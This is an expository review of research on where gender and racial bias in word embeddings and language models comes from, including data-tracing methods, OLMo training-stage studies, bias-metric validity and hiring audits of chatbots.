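An association score describes a whole corpus, so it can't show which documents produced it. A researcher could delete one document, retrain the vectors and see how the score changes, but doing this for every document in a large archive would take too much computing. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster method for GloVe. More recent studies examine which training documents influence the output of language models, which learn to predict text and can write whole stories.

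### Tracing a WEAT score to newspaper articles

Brunet and colleagues define a document's contribution as the score with the document minus the score without it:

Δ = B(w) − B(w̃)

Here B is the WEAT effect size, w stands for the vectors trained on the full corpus, and w̃ for the vectors trained without the document. Estimating w̃ without retraining is possible because GloVe fits each word's vector to that word's row of co-occurrence counts. Deleting a document changes a few counts and so changes the fitting error. If everything else in the model stays fixed, the word's new vector is approximately

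w̃ = w − H⁻¹g

where g is the slope of the new error at the old vector and H is the curvature of the error. In one dimension, suppose the error is (w − 3)² with the document and (w − 2.8)² without it. The slope at 3 is 0.4 and the curvature is 2, so the estimate moves from 3 to 2.8.

The researchers applied this method to 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. Science words lay closer to male words than arts words did, with an effect size of 1.14. Deleting a single article usually changes the score less than retraining from a new random start does, so they checked their predictions by deleting sets of 100 to 10,000 articles and retraining five times for each set. The predicted and retrained scores agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985) for the newspaper and a small Wikipedia corpus, on two WEATs.

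Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the association, or 0.07% of the archive, reversed it. Removing the top 10,000 also cut the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, although the researchers had picked the articles using GloVe. Removing random sets of 10,000 articles made no significant difference.

Most of the influential articles had effects that are easy to understand. Obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences strengthened the link between men and science, while a report on the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Some influential articles contained none of the listed science or arts words, only related ones, so counting direct co-occurrences would have missed them.

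The tracing is accurate, but it explains a fragile WEAT score more than the newspaper's general portrayal of women over twenty years, which surely doesn't depend on 1,000 articles. This test has only eight words in each list, and removing documents changes the vectors of rare words most. "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists, and many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers".

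### From Dolma to OLMo

The shortcut relies on GloVe's simple structure. A language model has billions of interdependent parameters, so researchers more often compare statistics of its training text with statistics of its output. They need a model with public training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, whose first version was trained on the Dolma corpus.

Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in sentences that mention the job. They then generated texts about the same jobs with three versions of OLMo 7B. The base model had only learned to predict text. The SFT version had also been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The Instruct version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more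 likely relative to the rejected one.

Each model produced about a million texts, using 23 prompts, four settings for randomness and 50 texts for each combination. The total was over 3 million. A program labelled a text male or female if all its gendered words were of one gender. It discarded texts that had words of both genders or no gendered words.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in the data. "Homemaker" leaned furthest, at 84.8%. The association score in the table is the average distance from an even split between women and men.

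| | Association score | Women's share compared with the data, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B base | 0.35 | −8.52 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.53 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.12 |

The Dolma sample and the Instruct model have the same association score, but compared with an even split, most jobs skewed male in the Dolma sample and female in the Instruct model's texts.

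In architecture and engineering, the published figures imply that women's share was about 19% in the data, 12% in the base model's texts and 70% in those of the post-trained Instruct model. In construction, women's share was about 13% in the data, 7% in the base model's texts and about a quarter after post-training, so the field remained mostly male.

Across occupations, women's share in the base model's texts correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, whatever the prompt or randomness setting. The correlation was moderate to low for the two post-trained models.

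### Measuring amplification

Amplification usually means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Thaler and colleagues measure it for each occupation as

women's share in the output − women's share in the data

and average the result over occupations. They call positive values amplification, but the sign shows only whether the output contains more women. For a mostly male job, a negative value means that the skew grew. For a mostly female job, it means that the skew shrank.

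Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, use a measure that tracks the size of the skew instead:

|women's share in the output − 50| − |women's share in the data − 50|

These invented shares show how the two measures differ:

| Women in the data | Women in the output | Change in women's share | Change in distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
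| 30% | 20% | −10 | +10 |
| 80% | 70% | −10 | −10 |
| 30% | 70% | +40 | 0 |

The third case resembles what happened to many jobs in the Instruct model. The distance measure does not detect the reversal at all, and Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out of their averages. The two approaches agree for the OLMo base model, where women's share fell by 8.52 points on average and the distance from an even split rose from 0.25 to 0.35. The overall average for the Instruct model is less certain, because the plain mean of its 22 published sector figures is about 33 points, not 27.

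Even a difference with the correct sign can exaggerate amplification if the training data and the output aren't comparable. Seshadri and colleagues compared the output of Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into images, with the captioned web images it was trained on. For 62 occupations, the generated images seemed 12.57 points more skewed than the training images.

Much of that gap came from the captions. Because of markedness, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The researchers never stated gender in their prompts. When they compared the output only with captions that also left gender out, amplification fell to 8.66 points. It fell to 4.35 points when they also chose captions worded like the prompts.

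The OLMo comparison probably has the same problem, since Dolma contains phrases such as "female engineer" and the prompts don't. It also counts words near the job title in the data but whole texts in the output. In an invented set of 100 texts about plumbers, 80 of the plumbers are men and 20 are women. Half the texts mention nobody else, and half also mention one customer, who is equally likely to be a man or a woman. If each person contributes one gendered word, 45 of the 150 words are female, or 30%. If whole texts are counted instead, and the 25 that contain both genders are discarded, 15 of the remaining 75 are female, or 20%.

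The same texts therefore give two results that differ by 10 points, slightly more than the average drop in the base model. Real data are messier than the example, so it can't show how much of the drop is an artefact. But it makes the finding that the base model amplifies the skew much less secure than the finding that the model correlates with the data.

### OLMo 3 at four stages of training

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, from October 2026, Manthan Gadhia, Alexander Hoyle and Karolina Stańczak followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

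At each stage the model wrote short life stories about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree, for a total of 19,200 stories. The prompt stated the person's gender for half of the stories and left it to the model for the rest. A separate language model, flan-t5-xl, then classified the person's gender in each story as male, female or unstated.

When the prompt left gender open, post-training made the model more likely to write about a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. Odds are the share of women divided by the share of men, so the effect on the share depends on where a job starts:

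| Women in the base model's stories (invented) | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

All three 95% intervals start at 1.65 or higher, which is strong evidence of a rise above the base model. The evidence that each later stage added to the rise is weaker, because the intervals for fine-tuning (1.72 to 3.11) and RLVR (2.14 to 4.62) overlap a good deal.

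The prompt also changed at the largest step. A base model can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a description that ended with the opening words of a story, but they told the three later versions to write a story. Some of the 2.31 may therefore come from the wording. DPO and RLVR used the same prompts as fine-tuning, so wording can't explain the smaller differences between those stages. The study of the older OLMo models has the same weakness, because its base model completed fragments such as "The plumber works", while the tuned versions answered requests to describe a specific person.

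Occupation still mattered far more than training stage. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. A university degree doubled the odds. Compared with US labour statistics for 2025, the models overrepresented women in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

Gadhia and colleagues also measured how much the content of stories varied when the model wrote several from the same prompt. When the prompt stated a gender, the base model's stories about women were more varied than its stories about men by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had little effect on those about women, so after RLVR the stories about women were less varied by about 0.49 standard deviations. A model can therefore write about more women and still write less varied stories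 about them than about men. The difference in variety largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

### Where the extra women come from

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither the ratio of female to male words in the fine-tuning text nor its pairing of occupations with gender explains the rise. Dolci, the set of 2.1 million prompts and answers used to fine-tune OLMo 3, contains 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. A model that copied this ratio would favour women by odds of only 1.08 to 1, and most occupations in Dolci appear more often with men.

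Thaler and colleagues faced a similar mismatch. In the fine-tuning data for the older OLMo, 61% of the gender associations were male. The researchers suggest that these data were balanced enough, compared with Dolma, to raise women's share. That could explain a move towards an even split, but it could hardly explain the female majorities that followed in many jobs.

DPO can shift a model further because it learns from the difference between two answers. In the older model's preference data, the imbalance toward male words was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Training on such pairs could favour women even though male words are more common in both sets. DPO can't explain the rise during supervised fine-tuning, which came first.

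The Dolci audit may also have measured the wrong text. The researchers classified users' messages to find the gender associated with each occupation, but fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to write the answers. Totals for the whole dataset can also hide a pattern in the relevant part. If a few thousand answers contain invented characters, most of them women, they could shape the model's stories without much effect on totals across millions of words. Counting characters by gender in the answers to creative requests would test this.

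Models other than OLMo show the same pattern. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten post-trained models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations. They inferred the main character's gender from the name, and the result matched their own labels in 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories. Women typically made up 65% to over 80% of a model's characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in five.

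For all ten models, the ranking of occupations from most male to most female still matched people's stereotype ratings more closely than it matched US employment figures. Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in word vectors, where stereotype ratings predicted occupation scores better than job shares did. A model can therefore write about more women in every job and still keep the jobs in their stereotyped order.

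Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to post-training because GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training, wrote 82% of its stories with a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text. The OLMo studies offer better evidence because they compare successive versions of one model.

### Two base models that disagree

In the OLMo studies, post-training raised the share of women but left the stereotyped order of occupations largely in place. Before post-training, the older base model wrote about a smaller share of women than its training data contained, whereas the OLMo 3 base model gave women a higher share than they hold in the US workforce in nearly all of 84 candidate occupations.

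| | OLMo 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 220 | 15, plus a check of the base model on 84 |
| Base model's prompt | A short unfinished sentence | A long description that asks for missing details, then an unfinished sentence |
| How researchers found gender | Lists of gendered words | A language model reading the story |
| Texts left out | Those with both genders or neither | Those with no clear gender |
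| Base model's result | Fewer women than in the data | More women than in the workforce |

The choice of jobs probably doesn't explain the surplus. Gadhia and colleagues chose some of the 15 jobs because the base model unexpectedly defaulted to women, but the surplus also appeared across the 84 candidates, so it wasn't confined to those jobs.

The prompts are a more serious possibility. The OLMo 3 prompt asked for a story about the person's background, aspirations and challenges, and told the model to fill in details such as "name, gender, ethnicity". Web pages that combine these topics may be profiles that feature women unusually often. By contrast, "On a typical day, the engineer ..." could come from almost any kind of text.

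Gender detection could widen the gap too. The word-list method discards a story about a woman who mentions her husband, and the equivalent story about a man and his wife. If writers mention spouses more often for women, as they do in Wikipedia biographies, the method will discard stories about women more often. The classifier avoids this problem and can handle first-person stories without gendered pronouns, which made up 15.9% of the OLMo 3 stories with a stated gender. When the prompt had stated a gender, the classifier's label matched it 90.5% of the time and named the other gender 5.5% of the time. Random errors of that size would turn a true share of 2% women into about 7%, but would barely alter a share near 50%.

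The training data also changed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a late stage of base model training, 100 billion tokens long, in which the developers deliberately mixed in instruction data and step-by-step reasoning examples to prepare the model for post-training. The OLMo 3 base model was therefore not trained only on raw web text. If the instruction data favored female characters, as later fine-tuning seems to, some of the effect of post-training would already be present in the base model.

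Prompts and training data seem more likely than detection errors to explain most of the disagreement, but the published results can't separate their effects. Running both sets of prompts on both base models, with one classifier for all the texts, would show how much each contributes.

### Changing the data and retraining

Jobs with more women in Dolma also tended to have more women in the older base model's output, and the correlation was strong. We would expect this if the model learned the association from sentences that contain both a job and a gendered word. But English-language corpora tend to share the same stereotypes, so the model's output would probably also correlate with a corpus it wasn't trained on. The model could also have learned the association from second-order co-occurrence instead of from sentences that contain both words.

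A weak correlation after post-training is equally hard to interpret, because the original data may still matter. Fine-tuning could shift the model's associations with some jobs more than others, while the old associations still determine much of the jobs' order.

A model's output also depends on how the model is trained, not just on the training text. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared models trained on the same data either to fill in missing words or to predict the next word. The models trained to fill in missing words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often.

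Testing whether skewed text causes bias in a model requires changing the text while keeping everything else the same. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models, describes an early example. The researchers took earlier saved copies of four models of different sizes and repeated the last 7% of training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On WinoBias, a test of which person a pronoun refers to, every retrained model chose the stereotyped answer less often, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites.

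Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change in two OLMo 2 models. They gave the models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They picked occupations for which a model answered correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrongly when it didn't. In training documents that mentioned those occupations, they swapped the stereotyped pronouns for the opposite ones, then repeated a short stretch of early training three times. As a control, they also repeated it with the original documents.

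The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models, for both mostly male and mostly female occupations. Since the documents and their order were otherwise the same, the pronouns must have caused at least part of the bias. Nadkarni and colleagues stress that the pronouns need not be the only cause, and their results suggest that other causes contribute. In a parallel experiment on facts, they removed every recent document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models answered fewer questions correctly but still did far better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

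Both experiments altered the text used to train base models and measured how the models interpret pronouns. Neither measured whom the models write about. Nadkarni and colleagues note that the same procedure could apply to other stages of training. For OLMo 3, researchers could swap the genders of the characters in the answers in Dolci, repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model, and count the women in the resulting stories.

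## Whether bias scores predict harm

The case for lowering the bias scores of word vectors assumes that biased vectors make the systems that use them treat groups differently, and that this treatment harms people, for example when a system ranks a qualified applicant's résumé too low. WEAT and similar scores measure only the vectors. If bias in the vectors is only weakly related to how a system treats groups, engineers can improve a score without making any system fairer, or trust a harmful system because its vectors scored well.

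### Word vectors in two tasks

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether the bias score of a word embedding predicts bias in systems that use it. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, scored them with WEAT and used them in systems for two tasks. One task was working out whom a pronoun refers to, which they tested on the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences in WinoBias. The other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

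The researchers made many versions of each embedding, some less biased than the original and some more. They either deleted sentences from the training text or moved the finished vectors. To weaken a stereotype, they could delete sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" or push the vectors for "she" and "housekeeper" apart. They didn't subtract a gender direction, because that leaves a word's neighbours largely unchanged.

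They then compared how well each system worked for different groups. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds. Researchers call equal precision "predictive parity" and equal recall "equality of opportunity". In this invented example, a detector examines 100 hateful tweets about each gender, mixed with harmless ones:

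| Tweets about | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Men | 60 | 5 | 92% | 60% |

The detector catches more of the abuse aimed at women, but it also censors more harmless tweets about them. Whether women fare worse overall depends on whether missing abuse or censoring harmless tweets does more damage.

In the pronoun task, WEAT scores from word2vec correlated moderately and positively with the gaps in both precision and recall. Scores from fastText did not correlate significantly with either. fastText builds each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so changing one word also affects others that share those fragments.

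In English hate-speech detection, the researchers found no overall correlation. For recall, the overall result combined a moderate positive correlation when they moved the vectors with a moderate negative one when they deleted text. In Spanish, they found no overall positive correlation for tweets about women or migrants.

The unaltered English embeddings also gave conflicting results, depending on the algorithm. With fastText, the detector was 10 points more precise for tweets about men than for tweets about women, but with word2vec it was 4 points less precise.

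Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, but still consider it a good way to describe human texts.

### Matching the word lists

A weak correlation is unsurprising if the two measures test different stereotypes. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, note that the standard WEAT lists cover subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias covers jobs such as physician and secretary.

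They repeated the English experiments with word lists drawn from the test data. For WinoBias, they used the dataset's occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find words typical of hateful tweets, harmless tweets and tweets about each gender. They also compared tweets in white-sounding and African-American-sounding English.

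Each correlation covers 45 versions of an embedding. The ranges include both algorithms and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

| Task | Correlation with matched lists | Correlation with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

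With matched lists, WEAT predicted the bias of the pronoun systems well. But Katô and Miyao also changed which words' vectors they altered. In the matched experiment, they moved the WinoBias occupations towards or away from the pronouns, which changed both the WEAT score and the system's bias. In the standard experiment, they moved words for careers, family, science and the arts, which may have left the tested occupations almost where they were. The high correlation shows that deliberately moving the relevant words also changes the system's bias. It is weaker evidence that WEAT could identify the fairer of two ordinary embeddings.

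A good score doesn't guarantee a fair system either. When WEAT was zero, the pronoun system's F1 was still about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences than on sentences that contradicted the stereotype. The system also learns from its own labelled examples, which may contain the same stereotypes.

For hate speech, correlations were weak even with the matched lists. Katô and Miyao suggest that detecting hate speech depends less directly on the associations WEAT measures, because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. In the pronoun task, the system has to connect an occupation with a pronoun, which is close to what the score measures.

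There may still be a small effect. If vectors place hateful words closer to men, a detector should flag more tweets about men, which would raise its recall for them and lower its precision. All eight matched correlations for precision and recall had the expected sign, but only one was significant at the 5% level. The eight results aren't independent, so the pattern is at most weak evidence of an effect.

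### The choice of test data

The wrong test data can hide a correlation even when the models and the bias measure stay the same. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied language models that predict a person's occupation from a short biography. They measured intrinsic bias by how easily a program could extract gender from a model's internal representations.

This measure explained 57% of the variation in one measure of unfairness in the predictions when researchers calculated it on the biographies, but 2.5% when Orgad and Belinkov calculated it on WinoBias sentences. An intrinsic measure is therefore more useful when it is calculated on text similar to what the system will process.

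Extrinsic measures depend on the test data too. Over 90% of the nurses in the biographies were women. On the original test set, the precision gap between women and men correlated at 0.71 with women's share of each profession. On a test set with equal numbers of women and men in every profession, the correlation was −0.89.

A change in the share of nurses who are women can reverse which gender has the higher precision, even if the program makes the same mistakes. Suppose a program recognises every nurse but also mistakes nine women and three men from other professions for nurses. If 90 of the nurses are women and 10 are men, its precision is 91% (90/99) for women and 77% (10/13) for men. If there are 50 of each, its precision is 85% (50/59) for women and 94% (50/53) for men.

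Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets, which prevent a profession's gender ratio from distorting the comparison. An employer would also want to know how the program performs on its actual applicants, who may not be balanced by gender.

### Status associations and decisions

Modern language models can express an association that doesn't affect their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. The study measured association from the models' answers instead of their internal vectors, so it tests a related link rather than WEAT itself.

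Eight models had to divide 100 points among possible universities or types of secondary school for a person with a given surname. The models gave high-status options 6 to 62 more points when the surname was elite than when it was common. The difference was significant for seven models. A comparison with rare surnames that had no particular status showed that rarity alone didn't explain the result.

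The models also scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Only the surname changed between versions of a candidate.

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect on decisions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |

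Abdullah X had set 0.10 standard deviations in advance as the limit for a practically small difference. For five of the eight models, the data ruled out an effect larger than that in either direction. The other three results were borderline or too imprecise to tell.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With so few models, a conventional 95% interval would run from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the study can't show that the two are unrelated. The small decision effects are more informative, because they show directly that a model can have a strong association that barely affects its decisions.

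The candidates had clear evidence of their merits, so there was little reason to guess from a surname. The associations might have more influence on decisions based on vague or incomplete information. Abdullah X also skipped the planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts because the project had exceeded its budget.

### Ranking résumés by cosine similarity

Some hiring tools could make decisions directly from embeddings. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated such a tool with three models that turn a whole document into a vector. The tool ranked résumés by their cosine similarity to a job description and selected the top 10%.

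The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added first names typical of Black men, Black women, White men and White women to the same résumés, and gave every applicant the surname Williams. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for each combination of the three models and nine occupations.

| Comparison | First group selected significantly more often | Second group selected significantly more often |
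|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% of tests | 8.6% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% |

The percentages show how often a difference was statistically significant, but not how many places a group lost. With so many comparisons between résumés and job descriptions, even a small difference could be significant.

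Name frequency also changed the racial result. In their main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in the Dolma corpus as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they instead chose names of similar frequency, the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

The main result therefore doesn't establish that the models rate Black applicants as less suitable because of their race, since the models may partly be penalising rare names. An applicant would lose the place either way, and a penalty on rare names would fall more heavily on Black applicants if their names are rarer on average. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because an engineer could adjust for name frequency or leave names out of the calculation.

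Occupational stereotypes explain the results poorly. The tests that favoured women included engineering, where women hold 15% of the jobs, but not human resources, where they hold 77%. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models have a general preference for White and male names. An association score for women and engineering would probably not have predicted where this system treated women worse.

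### Hiring audits of chatbots

Chatbots can screen applicants by answering a question instead of comparing vectors. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite fictional applicants to a telephone interview. The applicants came in pairs with the same qualifications but different names. The race test used 24,024 pairs for each model, and the gender test used 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models.

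The table gives some of the differences in invitation rates, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5, released in 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names or male names. Its racial gap was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters found among employers at 108 large US companies. The other models, all released in 2024 or later, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black and female applicants. The largest gaps were 3.01 points in favour of Black names, from a small Llama model, and 5.80 points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku.

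Associations in web text predict these results poorly. In the GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested, Black names lay closer to unpleasant words and male names closer to career words. Someone using those scores to predict how newer chatbots treat applicants would often get the direction of the bias wrong.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training. That fits the OLMo studies, in which post-training made models write about more women. But the hiring audit compares finished models that differ in many ways, and only one of them dates from 2023, so it can't show what caused the reversal.

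Other audits also found preferences for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions. It also describes JobFair, a test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one of three industries.

A model can favour women in one decision and disadvantage them in another, so an audit that tests only one decision can miss bias in the other. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man, and they rated women as more qualified. But they recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for men.

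Comparing two names can also miss a penalty that applies to both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names and found that some models scored résumés lower when they had any name, while others scored them higher. In the Chilean study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates 2.7 to 5.8 points lower with a surname than without one, whether the surname was elite, common or rare.

If 10,000 Black applicants went through a filter with GPT-3.5's two-percentage-point gap, about 212 fewer would receive an invitation than if they had White names. But these audits use invented applicants, so the harm is hypothetical until an employer acts on the model's answers.

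Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling doesn't establish that discrimination occurred.

### Generated workers in 41 occupations

Language models also create fictional people for stories, product design and research, where the main concern is representational harm. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for more than a million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, and compared them with 2023 US labour statistics.

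The models often gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. In the typical occupation, the share of workers with the same gender was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the workforce's. Twenty of these reversals favoured women. For example, women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models produced mostly female chefs. Women made up 78% of the engineers Gemini produced, compared with 15% of those in the workforce.

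The study's summary figures on gender contradict each other. In a regression that pools the models, they underrepresent women by 6.1 points. In separate regressions, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral overrepresent women by 7 to 11 points, and only Gemini underrepresents them. Yet Gemini also had the most reversals. The shares for individual occupations are easier to interpret than any of these averages.

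All four models departed from the statistics on race in similar ways. On average, they underrepresented White workers by about 31 points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Gemini described 99.9% of housekeepers as Hispanic.

Some of the gap for White workers probably comes from how workers are labelled. US labour statistics usually count a Hispanic worker in a racial category as well, most often White, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of people. If 70 of 100 workers are White and 20 of those 70 are also Hispanic, a model that described the same workers but labelled those 20 only as Hispanic would seem to underrepresent White people by 20 percentage points. This explains much less of the gap for Black workers, because relatively few Hispanic workers are also counted as Black.

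A 9-point difference is also larger for Black workers than for White workers, relative to each group's size. Van der Linden and colleagues describe the result as near-erasure from many occupations, with Black workers appearing mainly in a few roles such as security guard and bus driver.

The profiles didn't reproduce every inequality. In the occupations that could be compared, men's median earnings exceeded women's by $7,592 in the official statistics, but three of the four models typically gave men and women the same salary. The hiring study that found lower pay recommendations for women asked models to judge particular candidates, which may explain why its results differed.

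### Younger women and older men

Age is easier to compare with reality than traits such as warmth. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) compared the apparent ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. They found no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce, but women appeared younger than men on every platform in the study.

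Among celebrities whose ages the researchers could verify, women were 6.5 years younger than men on the film website IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These gaps may reflect whom the entertainment industry employs and photographs. The comparison with the workforce is more relevant for ordinary jobs, but the census data gave age and gender together only for broad industries, not individual occupations.

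Text showed a similar pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an older language model, the correlation between how male and how old a social category seemed was 0.87 across 3,495 categories. That correlation is very high, but it describes associations and doesn't give an age gap in years.

Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether the association affected a task by asking ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it tended to give older applicants higher scores, and being older raised men's scores more than women's.

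The extra advantage for men was small, about 0.04 points per year of age, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men, so the scores didn't simply favor men. The experiment shows how a skewed portrayal could affect a decision. If a woman used the model to draft her résumé, the draft might list less experience because of her name. In practice, she would probably correct invented dates and jobs before sending it.

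### Do skewed images change beliefs?

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether online images affect people. They recruited a nationally representative US sample, and 459 participants finished the task. The researchers randomly assigned some to search Google for images of occupations and others to search for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. The first group uploaded a picture of someone in each occupation and then estimated the average age of people who do that job.

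| Comparison | Difference in estimated age |
|---|---|
| After uploading a woman, compared with a man | 5.46 years younger |
| After uploading a woman, compared with the control group | 1.75 years younger |
| After uploading a man, compared with the control group | 0.64 years older |

The 5.46-year difference is the largest figure, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of images. The study randomly assigned whether people searched for occupations, but participants chose which picture to upload, so the gender of the person pictured was not randomized. Someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female might have been more likely to choose a young woman.

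Another comparison accounts for some of those existing beliefs. Control participants estimated that people in occupations they considered mostly female were 2.15 years younger than people in occupations they considered mostly male. The corresponding gap was about 0.84 years wider among participants who searched for images of occupations (p = 0.007). This suggests a modest effect, though occupations were classified by participants' beliefs in the control group and by the pictures they chose in the search group.

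The evidence about hiring choices is weaker. Participants in the control group recommended younger employees for occupations they associated with women and older ones for occupations they associated with men (a correlation of 0.58). They hadn't seen the occupational images, so this correlation can't show that images caused the preference. Participants also gave their age estimates immediately after uploading a picture, so the results don't show whether a change in beliefs would last or affect a real hiring decision.

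van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find careers harder to imagine when they don't see people like themselves in them, and that role models who defy stereotypes can increase motivation. This makes harm from generated profiles plausible. But their own audit measured the profiles, not the effect on readers.

### Is a stereotyped portrayal itself a harm?

On one view, a portrayal can be harmful even if it changes no decision. If a design team generates 100 imaginary customers and none are Black, the team has left Black people out of its work, whatever it does next. A degrading description can also wrong the people it describes even if readers reject it. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that leaving a group out can matter as much as exaggerating a stereotype about it.

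On the other view, a stereotyped association is a warning that calls for further tests. Orgad and Belinkov point out that the harm is clear when a hiring system misses more qualified women than qualified men, but that it is unclear what happens as a result of male names lying closer to career words than female names do. Abdullah X agrees that representational harm can matter even when it doesn't affect decisions, but argues that researchers should claim only the kind of harm they measured.

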